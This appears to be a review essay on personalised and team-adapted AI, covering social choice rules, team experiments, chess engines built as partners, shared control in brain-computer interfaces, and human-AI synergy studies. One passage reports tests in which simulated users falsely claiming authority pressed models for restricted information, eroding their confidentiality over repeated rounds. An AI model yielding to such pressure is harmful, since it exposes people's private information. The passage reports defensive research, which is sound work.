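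*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for rules that give each option a probability instead of picking a fixed winner. In this example, each format would have a one-in-three chance. For a monthly report, taking turns would have much the same effect. For anything important, the assistant should probably point out the disagreement and let the three of them talk it over.

All these rules come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites several position papers, including one by Conitzer and colleagues from 2024, that recommend using this theory to think about AI alignment. Most of that work concerns large populations of users, but the same arithmetic applies to a team of three.

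### Who knows what

Members of a team also rely on one another's knowledge. The analyst doesn't need to remember which substations are closed for repair, only that the operations manager knows. Psychologists call this *transactive memory*. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) traces the idea to work by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in 1985. Transactive memory depends on each person knowing roughly who knows what, trusting the others' expertise, and dividing the work accordingly.

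An AI with a shared memory could hold that directory. A new colleague could consult it on the first day, and it would still be available after the one person who knew whom to ask had left. But people build their own directories by dealing with each other, and they may do less of that if they can ask the AI. The 14 knowledge workers whom Meske and colleagues interviewed often went to an AI before they went to a person. They had learned what the AI was good at, but it recognised their expertise only temporarily, a limitation that persistent memory should reduce.

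An assistant that has a directory of who knows what may still use it badly. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models did substantially worse than their best member, even when the prompt identified the expert. Human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is. An assistant that serves people might do better than these all-AI teams, but an instruction in its notes to consult the operations manager doesn't guarantee that it will.

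How much a team gains may also depend on how well it already works. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams. Teams that used an AI diagnostic agent as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already among the better performers.

### The Cybernetic Teammate

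The best-known experiment on AI in teams ran at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day working remotely on real product problems from their own business units, and experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

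The published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* analyses 791 people. The working paper reported 776 because it left out 15 with incomplete surveys. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. In that comparison group, 5.8% of proposals reached the top tenth for quality.

| Group | Gain in average quality, in standard deviations | Change in share reaching the top tenth, in percentage points |
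|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | +3.7 |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 | +1.9 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | +9.2 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised average quality by about 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals. Their lead was significant over individuals without AI, but less certain over individuals with AI (p = 0.06) and pairs without it (p = 0.19).

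AI also seemed to even out the influence of the two partners. Proposals from pairs without AI clustered at the technical or the commercial end, probably depending on which partner dominated, while proposals from pairs with AI spread more evenly between the two. However, people with AI were worse at picking their own best idea. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop, and pairs without AI chose their best about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for those with AI.

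None of this is evidence for personalisation, because nobody adapted the AI to the teams. Participants used a general tool built on GPT-4, with the same hour of training and suggested prompts. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say the tool was not optimised for collaborative work. Most partners hardly knew each other, and the AI had no shared history to learn from because the experiment lasted only one day.

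### Team-adapted against generic AI

There seems to be no published experiment comparing an AI adapted to a particular team with a generic one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing an AI that responded to a group's conversation as it unfolded.

In one experiment, 414 people in 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member saw four shared attributes of each candidate and two that no other member saw. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In some groups, an AI without access to the right answer monitored the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, and it stepped in only when it rated one of these as useful enough.

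All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without AI, and in 56.5% of groups with AI, whether one AI addressed the whole group or each member had a private one. Groups with the shared AI revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 without AI, and participants found the shared version more usable than the private one. This is good evidence that an AI can help a group pool its knowledge. But the groups met only once, the AI carried nothing over from earlier work, and the comparison was with groups that had no AI.

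*Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) reports a laboratory test of tAIfa, an agent that gives a team feedback based on its own Slack messages. Teams with the feedback scored 62% on the task, compared with 60.4% for teams without it. The test had no group with generic AI feedback, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from adapting the feedback to the team.

### Risks particular to groups

A team's assistant can end up adapted mainly to whoever uses it most. Reward-model training normally adds up the errors over all recorded choices, so an analyst who rates 40 answers a week counts twenty times as much as a director who rates two. A developer can correct this by giving each member's ratings the same total weight. Memory is harder to correct, because the assistant has more notes about the people who talk to it more. Yang, Zhu and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule may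 favour assertive wording or the roles that appear most often. Ranking people by seniority avoids this but could entrench senior members' existing power.

The assistant may also accidentally reveal private information. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know that the analyst is busy at ten, but not that the analyst has a medical appointment. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 workplace scenarios like this one to test AI systems, all of which an AI could solve without revealing anything it shouldn't. Giving the systems memory made them better at leaving out information that was inappropriate to the task, but it also exposed more information to the wrong people. Every safeguard the researchers tried made the systems less useful.

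Long conversations can weaken confidentiality too. When simulated users kept asking for restricted information, some of them falsely claiming authority, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 overall but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues therefore argue for permission checks outside the model. Claude Tag has a roughly similar barrier, a separate memory for each private channel, but this doesn't keep information private between members of the same channel.

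A newcomer to a team uses an AI that other people have already shaped. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database assistant. One user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the assistant saves this. Another user later asks how many patients came last year, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong answer with no warning. In tests with GPT-4o, harmless conventions like this changed the results for later users in 57% to 71% of runs. The tests deliberately used conventions that could cause errors, so everyday rates should be lower.

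In a Slack setting, rewriting each exchange to remove personal conventions before saving it cut the rate from 57% to 6%. In one of the hospital databases, where the memory also contained program code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. Claude Tag lets anyone ask what it remembers about a channel and correct the entries. That helps a newcomer who suspects that "last year" has a local meaning, but correcting a shared memory changes the meaning for everyone else too.

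## How do a person and an AI coordinate closely enough to act as one unit?

Joint action depends on each side predicting the other. The hospital assistant and the newcomer both failed at this when they took "last year" to mean different things.

Prediction also matters when the analyst takes over a half-finished forecast. The assistant has to leave the work in a state this particular analyst can continue from, and the analyst has to know which parts are safe to build on.

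A more capable AI is not always a better partner, because it may start things that the person cannot finish.

### Chess engines with weak partners

Chess players often copy an engine's recommended move and then cannot find the follow-up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build engines that play well and also leave positions a weaker partner can handle. They tested these engines in two formats that put a strong player and a weak one on the same team.

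In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which member of the team plays it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", a chess variant popular with human players, the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak member was usually a version of Maia that imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess. The opposing team paired an identical Maia with a strong member called Leela, an open-source engine that plays better than any human.

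The researchers made their own strong members in three ways:

- The tree engine adds a search to Maia. It looks ahead using only Maia's estimates of which moves are likely and which positions are good, so it plans around what a player of that level would do.
- The expector contains models of the other players. In the tag-team format, it takes each promising move, works through the four possible results of the next two coin tosses, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
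- The attuned engine is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each engine's share of the points against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. The last row gives the result when a second Maia replaced the strong member.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, one against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
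| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | about 56% | 12.5% or less |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines lost heavily to Leela when they played alone but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. The second Maia did badly, so weakness alone did not make an engine a good partner.

In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance against 1.16. But the expector's weak partner played better than Leela's by a larger margin, losing an average of 3.37 points against 4.21.

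Part of that difference came from making the opposing Maia play worse. The expector scored 62.5% when Hamade and colleagues limited it to setting traps for the opponents' weak member, and 57% when they limited it to helping its own partner. The tree engine, the best at hand and brain, led its partner to choose slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen unaided, but made up for it by creating difficulties for the other side. An analyst's assistant has no rival analyst to trick, so the 57% figure is more relevant.

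Fitting the engine to a particular partner raised scores substantially. The researchers compared expectors built around models of two individual Lichess players with expectors built around a generic Maia. With the first player's model as partner, the individual version scored 68% and the generic one 57%. With the second, the scores were 66.5% and 53%.

However, an engine adapted to the wrong partner could be worse than an unadapted one. The tree engine built for the weak Maia scored only 41.5% when its partner was a Maia that imitates much stronger players. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for weak players take risks to exploit weak play, and that those risks backfire when a stronger player doesn't fall for them. The expector also dropped to 44% with a partner about as strong as the weak Maia but very different in style. If this carries over to people, an assistant fitted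 to a beginner could become a worse partner as the beginner improves.

All the partners in these experiments were programs, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. The individual expectors also had an unrealistic advantage, because the model they used to predict their partner was the partner itself. Real players are much harder to predict, even with a personal version of Maia, so an engine that planned around such a model would often mispredict the person's moves. Still, the experiments establish that playing strength and fitness as a partner are separate qualities.

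### Sharing control of a movement

Chess teammates act one after the other. In a powered wheelchair or a robotic arm, the human and the AI may both be steering at the same instant, and the device needs a rule for combining their commands. The simplest rule is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) × h + a × r

Here h is the human's command, r is the AI's, and u is what the device does. The number a is the AI's share of control, from 0 (the human steers alone) to 1 (the AI steers alone).

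Suppose someone wants a robotic arm to reach a cup 40 cm straight ahead. The arm moves forward at 10 cm per second, so the trip takes four seconds. The person's noisy signal also pushes the arm right at 4 cm per second. If the AI correctly guesses that the goal is the cup, its command has no sideways component. If it wrongly guesses that the goal is a phone 32 cm to the right of the cup, its command pushes the arm right at 8 cm per second.

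| AI's share, a | Miss if the AI guessed the cup | Miss if the AI guessed the phone | Leftward command needed to overrule the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 cm | 16 cm | none |
| 0.5 | 8 cm | 24 cm | 8 cm per second |
| 0.75 | 4 cm | 28 cm | 24 cm per second |
| 1 | 0 cm | 32 cm | impossible |

As a rises, a correct guess by the AI removes more of the person's error, but a wrong guess takes the arm further from the cup. The last column shows how hard the person has to steer left to keep the arm in line with the cup while the AI keeps heading for the phone. This effort grows in proportion to a / (1 − a). If the interface can register at most 10 cm per second of sideways movement, the person cannot reach the cup when a is above about 0.56, however clearly they signal that the arm is going the wrong way.

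Giving the AI a fixed share of control is therefore a poor design unless its guesses are very reliable. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes shared autonomy as a dynamic blend, which could mean that the AI takes more control when its estimate of the goal is more certain and gives it back when the person steers against it. Designers can also restrict what the AI does. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, most shared control in devices steered by brain signals has handled emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. These functions mostly let the user choose the destination.

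Users may also want more control than would give the best results. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which a high degree of autonomy could outperform direct control by brain signals, but users still preferred more control.

Another approach is to let the person choose the goal and the AI do everything else. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings from monkeys' brains and a simulated robotic arm. Their system reads a brief burst of brain activity once, before the arm moves, and converts it into a goal. A separate program then uses camera images to control all the reaching and grasping. The arm completed 81% of grasps when this program received a detailed pattern of brain activity, and 69% when it received only a label for the intended direction.

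Performance also depended on which part of the brain the signal came from. In mazes where the hand had to set off in one direction to reach a target in another, signals from the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, led to a grasp 77% of the time. The rate was 53% for signals from the primary motor cortex, which is more closely tied to the movement under way.

This arrangement means the user doesn't have to steer. But if the system misreads the goal, it keeps that goal for the whole attempt, and the arm will smoothly pick up the wrong object. Li and colleagues left it to later tests with people to address how a user could change the goal mid-attempt.

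### An AI copilot for brain signals

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, and software called a decoder turns it into commands. Electrodes worn in a cap don't require surgery, but they pick up a much weaker signal than implanted ones. The resulting commands are noisy, so help from an AI could make a large difference.

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system in which a decoder translated brain signals from a cap into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, while an AI copilot inferred what the person was trying to do and helped them do it. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested it with four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down.

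Participants had to move a cursor to each of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot raised the paralysed participant's target hit rate 3.9-fold. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports a 2.1-fold improvement for the other participants.

In the arm task, participants had to move four blocks to set positions on a table. The paralysed participant took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. The copilot used a camera to find the blocks and targets, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block once it came within an inch of a suitable spot.

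The supplement to the journal article *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* gives results for a simpler version in which participants moved a single block. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, still failing about two-thirds of the time. The others improved from 10 to 25 out of 32, from 3 to 8 out of 16, and from 12 to 30 out of 32. The four-block task was more forgiving because participants could pick up a misplaced block again.

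The 3.9-fold gain comes from one person, and the researchers chose people whose signals they could decode. They tested two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day but did not continue with them, because attempted leg movements did not change their brain signals enough. They say other mental actions might have worked for those two. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and notes that its tasks were not designed to resemble daily life.

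The team trained the decoders on each participant's own signals, but the experiment compared having a copilot with having none. It therefore shows the value of shared control, but not how much a copilot adapted to its user would add.

### When both sides learn

A brain–computer interface decoder trained on Monday's brain signals may work badly on Friday because the signals drift. The user is also learning, and tries different mental strategies after seeing what the device does. Wolpaw (2025), in *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles*, argues that the user acquires a skill that neurons and software produce together, and that the interface does more than read intentions.

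This causes a problem when both sides correct the same error. Suppose the signals drift so that a cursor veers 10 degrees to the right. The user corrects a share p of the error and the decoder corrects a share q, each without knowing what the other is doing. The remaining error is

10 × (1 − p − q) degrees

If both correct the whole error, the cursor now veers 10 degrees to the left, and the next round of corrections sends it back. If the user corrects 60% and the decoder only 10%, the error falls to 3 degrees and then to less than 1. Real brains and decoders are far more complicated, but *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, also warns that mutual adaptation can destabilise control as well as improve it.

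Wolpaw cites a review that tentatively concluded that users learn best with decoders that adapt slowly or infrequently. This makes sense, because something that stays the same is easier to learn to use. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (Ganguly and Carmena, 2009) had found that the brain's way of controlling a neuroprosthetic device can become stable, easy to recall and resistant to interference.

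Ganguly later led a study at the University of California, San Francisco, that dealt with drift. The participant could not move or speak after a stroke, and had sensors on the surface of his brain. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* explains that when he imagined movements, the brain patterns kept the same shape but shifted location slightly from day to day. The researchers trained the AI on two weeks of his recordings so that it could learn to allow for the shifts.

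At first the paralysed man's control of the robotic arm was imprecise. After practising on a virtual arm that gave him feedback, and a few sessions with the real one, he could pick up blocks and take a cup from a cabinet. The system worked for seven months, with a 15-minute "tune-up" after the first few months. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Powered Brain Implant Lets Paralyzed Man Control Robotic Arm*, adds that the brain patterns for different movements became easier to tell apart with practice, but only while the brain-computer interface was in use, so the user was adapting to the decoder as well.

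A decoder can also adapt continuously if it learns selectively. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. A decoder turned his attempts to speak into text, using signals from electrodes implanted in the part of his brain that controls speech. He used the decoder at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words per minute.

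The decoder kept training in the background on Harrell's new sentences, mixed with data from three earlier days. The software set aside about a third of the new sentences for testing and adopted an updated decoder only if it did better on them. This makes the decoder less likely to overfit to noise in a single day's data.

Harrell adapted too, gradually switching from trying to speak aloud to mouthing words silently because it took less effort. His speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, accuracy was over 99% when he voiced them and 96.5% when he did not, so he accepted some extra errors for speed and comfort. Nobody told him to switch, and a decoder fixed on his voiced speech might have made it harder.

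In everyday use, the decoder got 53% of sentences completely right, Harrell corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct. That is less consistent than the test results, and Card and colleagues mention fatigue, speed, sentence length and topic among the reasons. They also upgraded the decoder several times, so the improvement over the two years does not come from mutual adaptation alone. (They saw no temporary drop when they replaced its whole design on day 600, although updates can break a user's mental model.)

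These two studies had one main participant each. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a somewhat larger experiment, in which ten people controlled a device for six hours while the decoder updated itself using the brain's response to noticing an error. Accuracy rose by about 20%.

The shared-control problem also arises in speech decoders, which use a language model to turn uncertain sounds into likely sentences. *From Neurons to Conversation* warns that the result may be more fluent than the brain signals justify. One sentence that Harrell rated as wrong included "the premium waters for the anna doll", an error anybody would notice. A wrong sentence is more dangerous when it sounds like something he would say, and a decoder closely personalised to him would probably produce more of those. Harrell can check and correct the text, but a listener may not be able to tell that it is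 wrong.

### Agreement and accuracy

When an AI gives advice but the user decides, its accuracy helps only if the user takes the advice. Suppose an analyst is confident about ordinary weeks but unsure about public holidays. An AI that is accurate about holidays would fill that gap. But if it keeps contradicting the analyst about ordinary weeks, the analyst may stop trusting it and ignore its advice on holidays too. An AI whose judgements are similar to the analyst's will keep their trust, but will add less to what they already know.

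Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical model. When people are confident, they follow their own judgement. When they are unsure, they accept the AI's advice with probability

r = 1 − d

where d is how often the AI disagrees with them in the cases where they are confident. Their accuracy in the unsure cases is then r times the AI's accuracy plus (1 − r) times their own.

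Suppose the analyst makes 100 forecasts and is confident in 60 of them. The analyst gets 90% of the confident ones and 50% of the unsure ones right, or 74 in total. A complementary AI gets 90% of the unsure cases right but disagrees with the analyst in 40% of the confident ones. An aligned AI disagrees in only 5% of the confident cases but gets 55% of the unsure ones right.

| Adviser | Chance that the analyst accepts its advice when unsure | Accuracy in unsure cases | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
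|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 74 |
| Aligned AI | 95% | 55% | 76 |
| Complementary AI | 60% | 74% | 84 |
| Aligned AI for confident cases, complementary AI for unsure ones | 95% | 88% | 89 |

In the last row, Amin and colleagues propose training two models and showing the person whichever suits the case. One model is trained to match the person's judgement where the person is confident, and the other to be right where the person is unsure.

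A deployed system usually can't see how confident its user is, so Amin and colleagues have each model estimate its own confidence and show the advice of the more confident one. The aligned model should be more confident in the cases it was trained for, where the person's answers are predictable, and the complementary model in the rest. They prove that this rule performs almost as well as one that uses the user's actual confidence, if the models' confidence estimates are accurate and differ in the expected way.

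They also prove that the advantage of two models over the best single one is at least

κ × μ × p(1 − p) × D² / 2

Here p is the share of cases in which the person is confident, D measures how far apart the two models' parameters are, and μ measures how quickly errors increase as a model moves away from its best parameters. κ is 2α − 1, where α is the person's accuracy when confident, so an α of 90% gives a κ of 0.8. If the person's confident answers are right only half the time, κ is 0 and the guaranteed advantage disappears. The advantage is largest when confident and unsure cases are equally common.

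The proof applies to simple models whose errors follow a smooth bowl-shaped curve. Two models and a switching rule together form a larger model, so the paper's conclusion that "one model is not enough" may not hold for a single large model, which might learn to tell the cases apart and respond accordingly.

Amin and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they don't. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

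| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the human with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The complementary AI was much less accurate than the standard one but led to slightly better decisions, much as the weaker chess engines made better partners. People were worse off with the aligned AI than with no adviser.

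Switching gave the best result, but some of the gain may come from better advice, because the pair of models was nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard AI. The pair alone was also right more often than the human with its help, so this was not synergy. The researchers simulated the decisions from people's earlier answers and the same assumptions about trust that motivated the design, so no live participants used the advice.

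Those assumptions make agreement look safer than it is. In the model, confident people never change their minds, so an AI that agrees with their mistakes does no harm. In the example, the analyst gets six confident forecasts wrong, and none of the advisers can prevent any of them. Real people sometimes reconsider when an adviser objects, and an objection would help most on those six forecasts. The analyst's trust would also have little basis, because an AI that repeats their views on ordinary weeks gives them no evidence that it understands holidays.

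## Does personalisation help people reach their goals?

Suppose an analyst gets 74 out of 100 forecasts right working alone and 85 with an AI's help, while the AI alone gets 90 right. The AI has helped the analyst, but if accuracy is all that matters, the company would do better to use the AI's forecasts alone.

Researchers call it *augmentation* when a human and an AI together perform better than the human alone. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the two together must also outperform the AI alone. To test personalisation, researchers also need to compare the personalised AI with a generic version of the same AI.

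There is good evidence that AI augments people, and some evidence of synergy. There is little evidence that personalisation increases either, and most of it comes from two marketing experiments.

### Better than the human, worse than the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because studies that found this gain appeared more likely to be published.

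A lot depended on which partner was stronger. In one set of experiments, people did different tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, when the human was better alone than the AI, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

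The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. That gain could be chance, since it is based on only 34 results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

These experiments predate most current assistants, but the overall pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis designed to add new studies as they appear, also finds that human-AI combinations do better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

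### How a pair can beat both partners

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when synergy is possible for yes-or-no judgements, meaning that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, synergy requires two conditions. The person must be right more often than wrong when overruling the AI, which makes the pair more accurate than the AI alone. The AI must be right more often than wrong when the person gives way to it, which makes the pair more accurate than the person alone.

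The researchers checked this against seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the studies compare as follows:

| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor kept own answer and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor kept own answer and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor switched to the AI's answer and was right | 46 | 827 |
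| Doctor switched to the AI's answer and was wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of doctor alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of doctor with AI | 77% | 80% |

The first four rows count only the cases where doctor and AI disagreed. With the knee scans, doctors who overruled the AI were wrong more often than right, so the AI would have done better without them. With the bowel lesions they were right about four times out of five, and the pair beat both partners. (Doctors also sometimes changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, which made a small difference to the totals.)

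Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Doctors in those four studies kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and were wrong more often than right when they did. They overruled the AI often, but in the wrong cases. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. An analyst would need a better mental model of where the AI fails, which general encouragement to trust or resist it would not provide.

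Synergy also depends on the partners making different mistakes. Suppose the analyst and the AI each get 80 out of 100 forecasts right. If they get the same 20 wrong, choosing between their answers can't get more than 80 right. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on only about 4, so someone who always chose the correct answer when either partner had it would get about 96 right.

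*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once the partners' errors are too closely correlated, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better partner. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that current models do not naturally meet the conditions for synergy on several real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

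Personalisation could be a problem when an assistant is trained to give the forecasts that an analyst would have given. It will probably copy the analyst's mistakes, and the more closely it matches the analyst's forecasts, the less it can add to them. An assistant can learn the analyst's preferred spreadsheet and vocabulary without copying those mistakes.

### Synergy in conversation

In most of these studies, people received a piece of advice and accepted or rejected it. In a conversation, they can also question the AI, give it missing information, and reach an answer neither would have found alone.

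*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. People's accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and about 16 with Llama. In both cases, people working with the chatbot scored higher than either did alone.

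People improved even on questions that their chatbot could not answer alone, so they were not just copying its answers. The two chatbots' scores were 32 points apart when they worked alone but only about six points apart when they worked with a person. As with the chess engines, a chatbot's accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how well it worked with a person.

The researchers also estimated how good each person was alone and with AI, using the formula

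P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each person has separate abilities for working alone and with AI, and each question has a separate difficulty in each condition. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, so the people who did best alone were not reliably the best with AI. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than alone, partly because the strongest people had little room to improve.

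In a study by Riedl and Weidmann, people did better with AI if their messages took account of what the chatbot knew and could do. Doing so did not significantly predict how accurate they were when working alone. How much each person did this varied from question to question, and the chatbot gave better responses when they did it more. This fits the idea that a good mental model of the chatbot helps, but the study was observational, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a well-specified prompt might get a better response whatever the person was thinking.

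They conclude that the human adapts to the AI while current models do not yet adapt to the human. Their evidence is indirect. People's gains followed a stable pattern and depended little on the particular combination of person and question. The chatbots also had no stored information about their users, so they had little to adapt to. Personalisation might supply what was missing, but this study did not test it.

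Riedl and Weidmann ran a similar analysis on an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so the lack of conversation may not be the whole explanation.

### Measuring synergy as information

A gain over the human alone could come entirely from copying the AI. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, therefore propose dividing up the information that the partners carry about an outcome, such as whether the final answer is right:

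total information = unique to the human + unique to the AI + shared by both + synergistic

Synergistic information is available only from the two partners together. Riedl and Rosas apply this idea to the chatbot experiment. On questions the AI cannot answer alone, its answers are almost no help in predicting the outcome, so the information unique to the AI must be close to zero. On questions that are also very hard for people, the information the partners share must be close to zero too. People still improved on such questions, and Riedl and Rosas argue that this improvement must be mostly synergistic. Synergy also includes cases where the AI's questions bring out something the person knew but had not used.

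This is a useful way to rule out copying, but synergistic information doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the analyst and the AI are each right 80% of the time, independently, and they combine their answers in a way that makes the joint answer right only when exactly one of them is right. Predicting the outcome requires knowing about both partners, so most of the information is synergistic, yet the joint answer is right only 32% of the time. An operator still needs to compare the joint result with what the better partner achieves alone.

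### An assistant with a profile of its user

*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) compared personalised and generic assistants. The 331 participants were US online workers with experience in marketing, design or product management. They took tests of personality, reasoning, emotional intelligence and creativity, then told an AI interviewer about their experience and how they liked to work. GPT-4o condensed each participant's test results and interview into two summaries of about 200 words each.

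Participants then wrote a short marketing campaign for a fictional company selling lab-grown steak, with GPT-4o as their assistant. The researchers randomly gave 116 people a generic assistant and 114 an assistant with their own summaries in its prompt. The remaining 101 got an assistant with a different participant's complete profile, though the paper calls this assistant "partially personalized".

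A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the campaigns from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric. People whose assistant had their own profile scored 0.59 points higher than people with the generic assistant (p = 0.005). The table lists this gain and others.

| Measure | Own profile | Someone else's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, detailed rubric (1–10) | +0.59 | +0.56 |
| Same rubric, average of three larger models | +0.36 | +0.26 (not significant) |
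| Quality, simplified criteria (1–5) | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Creativity, top third of campaigns only | +20.5 | +15.5 |

A stranger's profile worked almost as well as the participant's own. This may be because participants had similar occupations, so their profiles were much alike, or because having any profile changed how the assistant behaved. Assistants with the user's own profile asked fewer questions and delivered more finished material. Their users changed about 65% of the words in the suggested campaign, compared with about 80% for users of the generic assistant.

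GPT-4o working alone wrote campaigns that scored 8 out of 10, which only about a third of participants achieved. So people with personalised assistants may have scored higher simply because they kept more of the AI's text. Consistent with this, adding a profile to the prompt did not significantly improve the campaigns in simulations without people.

The 0.59-point gain also controls for the number of messages people sent. Those with personalised assistants sent about 2.3 fewer, and each extra message was associated with a score 0.06 points higher. Without that adjustment, the gain would be roughly 0.59 − 2.3 × 0.06, or 0.45 points.

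Human judges gave weaker support. Two hundred managers, consultants and market researchers compared pairs drawn from 100 of the campaigns. Their ratings correlated well with the language model's (r = 0.72) and favoured personalisation, but not significantly (p = 0.14). The sample was smaller, so this does not refute the main result. However, the language model's ratings also showed no significant effect when it used the same simple criteria as the humans. They did show one under a third set of criteria (a gain of 0.50, p = 0.008). The benefit therefore appears under more than one set of criteria, but not under all of them.

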